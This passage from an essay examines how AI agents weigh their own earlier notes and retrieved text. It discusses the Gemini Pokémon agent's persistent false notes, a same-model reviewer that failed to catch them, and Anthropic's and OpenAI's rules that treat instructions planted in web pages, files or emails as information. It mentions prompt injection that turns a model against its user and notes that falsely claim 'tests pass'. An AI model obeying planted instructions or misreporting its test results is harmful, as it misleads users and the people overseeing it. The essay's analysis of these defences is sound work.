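With the longer note, the two views lead to nearly the same advice. On both, the agent can look at the evidence and might notice that the three skipped tests cover payments. On the preservation view, this is like the detective going back over his clues. On the testimony view, the agent now relies less on the earlier run's judgment and more on the log.

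It still relies on the log, though, and anyone who could falsely write "tests pass" could also write "212 passed". A log that the testing program saves directly is better evidence than one the model types from memory, just as the map in the Pokémon system was better than the model's summaries. Running the tests again gives the best evidence. If this takes two minutes and the release affects thousands of customers, the agent should do it, however good the note is.

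An agent can treat its notes as testimony without checking them every time it uses them. If it repeated all its earlier work, it might as well have no notes, just as Burge's mathematician would never finish her proof if she had to prove line 3 again every time she used it. If the agent's notes have usually turned out to be right, and only the agent can edit them, it has good reason to rely on most of them and check only claims that are important, possibly out of date or easy to test.

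Careful note-writing also helps. Anthropic advises developers to have Claude mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end. But a later run that reads "complete" can't tell whether the earlier run tested the feature this way unless the note also describes the test.

### Why false notes last

The Pokémon system shows how a false note can survive. Suppose the model wrongly writes that a guard will move if the player leaves a building and returns. It makes this a goal and spends its next actions trying to get the guard to move. The next summary describes those attempts and repeats the reason for them. After 1,000 turns, the system compresses that summary along with the others, and the model no longer has the original turns, where it could have found the mistake.

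By then the claim may appear in several places, and the model has to correct all of them. If it has a 70% chance of correcting each of four copies, independently of the others, it has only a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of correcting all four. Any remaining copy can get back into the next summary. The copies can also make the claim look better supported, since models tend to give extra weight to repeated text even when every copy comes from one source.

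Google's account comes from watching one system play a game, and it doesn't measure how often false notes persist. Zeng's experiment is more controlled, and in it a wrong name usually survived three further relays. But those agents had nothing to check the name against, whereas the Pokémon agent could have tested its beliefs in the game but often kept them anyway.

### When the same model agrees with its note

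An agent might check a note by thinking the question through again. Reaching the same conclusion confirms the note less than it seems to, because the two judgments are far from independent.

Suppose the agent hasn't run any tests and judges from reading the code that they would pass. Its prior odds that they would pass are 1 to 1. A single run of the model reaches this judgment 90% of the time when the tests would pass and 30% of the time when they would fail. A note recording the judgment therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

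If a second run judged independently, its agreement would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. But the second run has the same weights and is likely to misread the same line of code. Suppose it agrees with a correct first judgment 95% of the time and with a mistaken one 90% of the time. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds only to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 0.76.

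Reading the note first makes the problem worse, because the second run then begins with the first run's answer in its context. Anthropic's memory tool includes an instruction for Claude to read its notes before doing anything else. That order suits an agent resuming its work, but not one checking its earlier judgment. A developer could remove the note's influence by having a new run answer the question before it opens the notes, but this would not remove errors that both runs share.

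The Pokémon system had a reviewer of this kind. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context as the instance playing the game, criticised its play, and tried to point out hallucinations. *Gemini 2.5* nevertheless names this reviewer as one cause of the agent's fixations. The reviewer had the same training as the player and was reading the player's false notes.

Even a reviewer with no notes might have made the same mistake about the tea, because the confusion came from training. In a second playthrough, Zhang's system included an instruction for the model to act as a new player and ignore what it had learned about the game. This seems to have prevented several hallucinations, though it may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge. One playthrough isn't enough to determine how much the instruction helped.

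Evidence from outside the model would have been more useful than another opinion from Gemini. The agent could have bought a lemonade from the vending machine and offered it to the guard.

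## Developers' rules for trusting retrieved text

Gemini treated the claims in its notes about Pokémon as true and pursued the goals in them. Accepting a text's claims is different from following its instructions. Two leading developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and their rules on retrieved text mostly cover instructions.

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Anthropic released it on 21 January 2026, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The text as of June 2026 has no version date. OpenAI (2025) publishes its own document, the Model Spec, in dated versions. The 27 October 2025 version has detailed rules on text from tools, files and web pages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026,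 and the summaries of those updates mention no change to these rules.

### Believing a source and obeying it

A **theoretical authority** is a source whose word gives people a reason to believe something, such as a doctor who says that a drug causes drowsiness. A **practical authority** is someone whose instructions give people a reason to act, such as a police officer directing traffic. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a practical authority's instruction replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. If the officer waves a driver to the left, the driver should go left, even if the road on the right is shorter.

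A source can have the authority to instruct a model without being reliable about facts, and it can be reliable without having that authority. A user can tell a model to write in French and still be wrong about the date of the French Revolution. A medical journal may be right about nearly everything it prints, but no degree of accuracy entitles it to tell the model what to do.

Anthropic and OpenAI both assign the authority to instruct a model by role. Anthropic calls the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to "principals". These are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Search results, documents and tool results are "conversational inputs", which don't have that authority. OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels, from its own fixed rules down to defaults that context can override. Below these is a level called "No Authority", for tool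 outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. Under that rule, a model shouldn't adopt a goal from an old note unless someone with authority has told it to follow its notes.

In a March 2026 article, OpenAI describes this ranking as a framework for deciding "which instructions should apply". The ranking doesn't order sources by how likely they are to be right.

### The two texts compared

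| Retrieved text | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a page, file or email | Information, not commands | Information, unless someone with authority delegates some to the text |
| Good tools and poor websites | Trust an established tool unless it is clearly faulty; be sceptical of unreliable sites | Consider how trustworthy the source is before following its instructions |
| A subagent's report | A conversational input, like a search result | No separate rule for reports; as tool output, a report would have no authority |

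The companies word their rules about instructions in retrieved text almost identically. OpenAI's first Model Spec already had the rule, which the blogger thezvi called "very good" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The rule is mainly there to protect users, because people sometimes try to turn a model against its user by planting instructions in text it will retrieve.

OpenAI describes the exceptions in more detail. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow the project's README file and relevant code comments, because the user would want that. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm, the model should ask first. In other cases, it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

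The README's authority comes from the user, much as a warehouse manager can direct a visiting driver because the driver's employer said to do as the manager asks. That authority has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but some of them would weaken security, so the model should stop and ask.

Anthropic is more explicit about subagents. An orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its subagents, so they should give weight to its instructions, but it should treat what they send back only as input. If a subagent reports that a company has no Sunday ferry and adds "ask the user for another date", the orchestrator can look for a different ferry company instead. OpenAI focuses on what subagents may do. A model may start them only with authorisation, and they must keep to the limits the user agreed to and stop when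 told. Following these rules does not ensure that a subagent's report is true.

### A ferry timetable

Suppose a user asks when the Sunday ferry leaves. The ferry company's page reads: "The Sunday ferry leaves at 10:15. Email us your name and phone number to reserve a seat."

The first sentence is a claim, and the model may believe it to the extent that the company is trustworthy. The company deserves a good deal of trust here because it runs the boat and would annoy its customers by giving the wrong time. The second sentence is an instruction, and under either developer's rules, the model shouldn't send the email merely because the instruction appears on the page.

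But the instruction also contains the information that the company takes reservations by email, which the model can believe on the same grounds as the departure time. A good answer would give 10:15 and add that the company asks passengers to reserve by email. The user can then decide whether to do so.

If the user had asked the model to reserve a seat, the request would cover sending the email, and the model could follow the steps on the page. If the company also wanted a large nonrefundable payment, the model should check with the user first.

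An instruction can also be a reason to doubt the claims around it. Anthropic says, for example, that if an email contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them. If the ferry page included an instruction to AI systems that had nothing to do with ferries, the model should ignore it and check the timetable elsewhere, because the page's author would seem to be trying to influence models.

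### Where the rules stand on testimony

Anthropic leaves most questions of belief to Claude's judgment, but its examples support different views of testimony. Reductionists and anti-reductionists could both accept one of them, that Claude may trust "a well-established programming tool" unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty. This looks like the default trust that anti-reductionists defend, but a tool becomes well established by working for many people over a long time, and Hume would count that record as evidence.

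The two theories could also agree about "low-quality or unreliable websites", since a site's known unreliability is a defeater. They disagree about a site with no known record, and Anthropic's examples don't include such a site.

Anthropic does ask for evidence for one kind of claim. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. This is a limited form of reductionism, and it is justified because people may imitate the company to manipulate Claude, and a model that believed them would probably give their instructions more weight.

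OpenAI's statement that "a random web page should not be trusted at all" comes from a passage about whether to follow instructions in tool outputs. It is therefore more reasonable to read it as denying that the page has authority over what the model does than as a rule about believing facts. On that reading, it is compatible with both reductionism and anti-reductionism. If it applied to facts, it would seem much stricter than anything in Hume, since the model couldn't use an unfamiliar ferry company's timetable and a web search would often be pointless.

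The same caution applies to OpenAI's phrase "untrusted data". OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in marked blocks or a format such as JSON, so that the model can separate it from their own instructions. If a user pastes in an article without quotation marks, the model should try to work out where the article begins and ends. Marking text helps the model tell whose instructions it contains, but doesn't change how likely the text is to be true. For example, the model has no reason to doubt the dates in an excellent encyclopedia just because a developer put it in an untrusted block.

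Someone with practical authority can also tell a model what to rely on. Anthropic gives the example of an operator who tells Claude to trust what users say about their occupations. A medical company might do this so that nurses get detailed answers about drugs. The instruction would give Claude a reason to treat a user who claims to be a nurse as one, but it is good evidence that the claim is true only if the operator has some way of knowing, such as checking nursing licences at sign-up.

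### Conflicts, single pages and false prices

Neither developer's rules settle what a model should do when two official sources disagree. For example, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagree about vaccines and autism. Both have excellent credentials, so advice to be sceptical of low-quality websites doesn't help a model choose between them.

Other parts of the two documents help somewhat. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this puts Claude in tension with official scientific or government bodies, according to its section on honesty. OpenAI, in a section on objectivity, asks the model to give each view attention in proportion to its support. Both principles favour answering the parent's question from the studies and then explaining the dispute. But the model still has to judge how strong the evidence is and whether the bodies that agree reached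 their views independently.

The developers' examples sort whole tools and websites by quality, which may not catch a false claim found on only one page. Such sorting wouldn't have exposed Thomas Germain's hot-dog article, because the site belonged to a respected journalist.

OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". This could help when a user asks who won an imaginary contest, but a model would still need to recognise that one self-published article is poor support for the premise that the contest took place.

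A model that never takes instructions from a source can still act badly if it believes false information from it. Suppose a user asks for a seat on the cheapest ferry, and one company's page still shows last year's lower price. The model may book with the wrong company even though it followed only the user's instructions.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules because rules often fail to anticipate unusual cases. It makes exceptions when mistakes would be very serious, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. These exceptions explain why the rule about instructions is firm, and they also give developers some reason to adopt firmer rules about certain beliefs. For example, companies already publish articles that rank their own products first, and they have more reason to do so if models repeat the rankings.

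A rule against believing what companies publish about themselves would be too broad, because it would stop a model from trusting a ferry timetable or a bakery's opening hours. A narrower rule might forbid recommending a product solely because its seller ranks it first. This would do little harm to honest sellers, since a model could still recommend their products based on an independent test. Developers could write similar rules for other claims that people often have a motive to fake, and leave the rest to the model's judgment.

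### Trust that an agent has to earn

The developers' rules are about what a model should trust, whereas Marchal and colleagues ask when people should trust AI agents. Their framework requires three properties that others can verify: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour.

The framework is mainly about people's trust in agents, but an orchestrator could apply it to a subagent. Competence might mean a good record on similar tasks. A falsifiable report would be specific enough that the orchestrator could find out if it was wrong, so "the company's timetable gives 10:15" is better than "ferries run in the morning". A virtuous subagent would admit that the timetable didn't load instead of guessing.

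This is closer to reductionism than anything in the developers' general advice on tools and websites, because the agent has to show that it deserves trust. Marchal and colleagues also adopt the reliabilist view that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, if it tracks the truth reliably. The two requirements together resemble Jennifer Lackey's position, which also has requirements for both the source and the hearer.

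Marchal and colleagues also propose shifting some of the work away from the model that reads a claim. They call for technical systems that record provenance and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Provenance records would have helped with the imaginary Google update if they had shown that the blogs were copying one another. They would help much less with the vaccine dispute, where everyone can already see which organisation made which claim, and a model would still have to decide which organisation had the better evidence.

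### Whether models follow the rules

Both developers present their documents as aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. Neither company seems to have published a test of how well its models follow these rules for trusting sources.

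In Pradhan and Goley's study, a general instruction to think critically made almost no difference to how models treated flawed statistics. This is indirect evidence that asking a model for good judgment may not be enough. But Pradhan and Goley put their instruction in the prompt, while Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, which may work better.

Some models that easily gave up correct answers in one of Basta and colleagues' two experiments always waited for an identity check in the other. This suggests that models can be better at following a rule about actions than at judging claims, so a developer shouldn't take a model's refusal to follow a web page's instructions as evidence that it will be careful about the page's factual claims.
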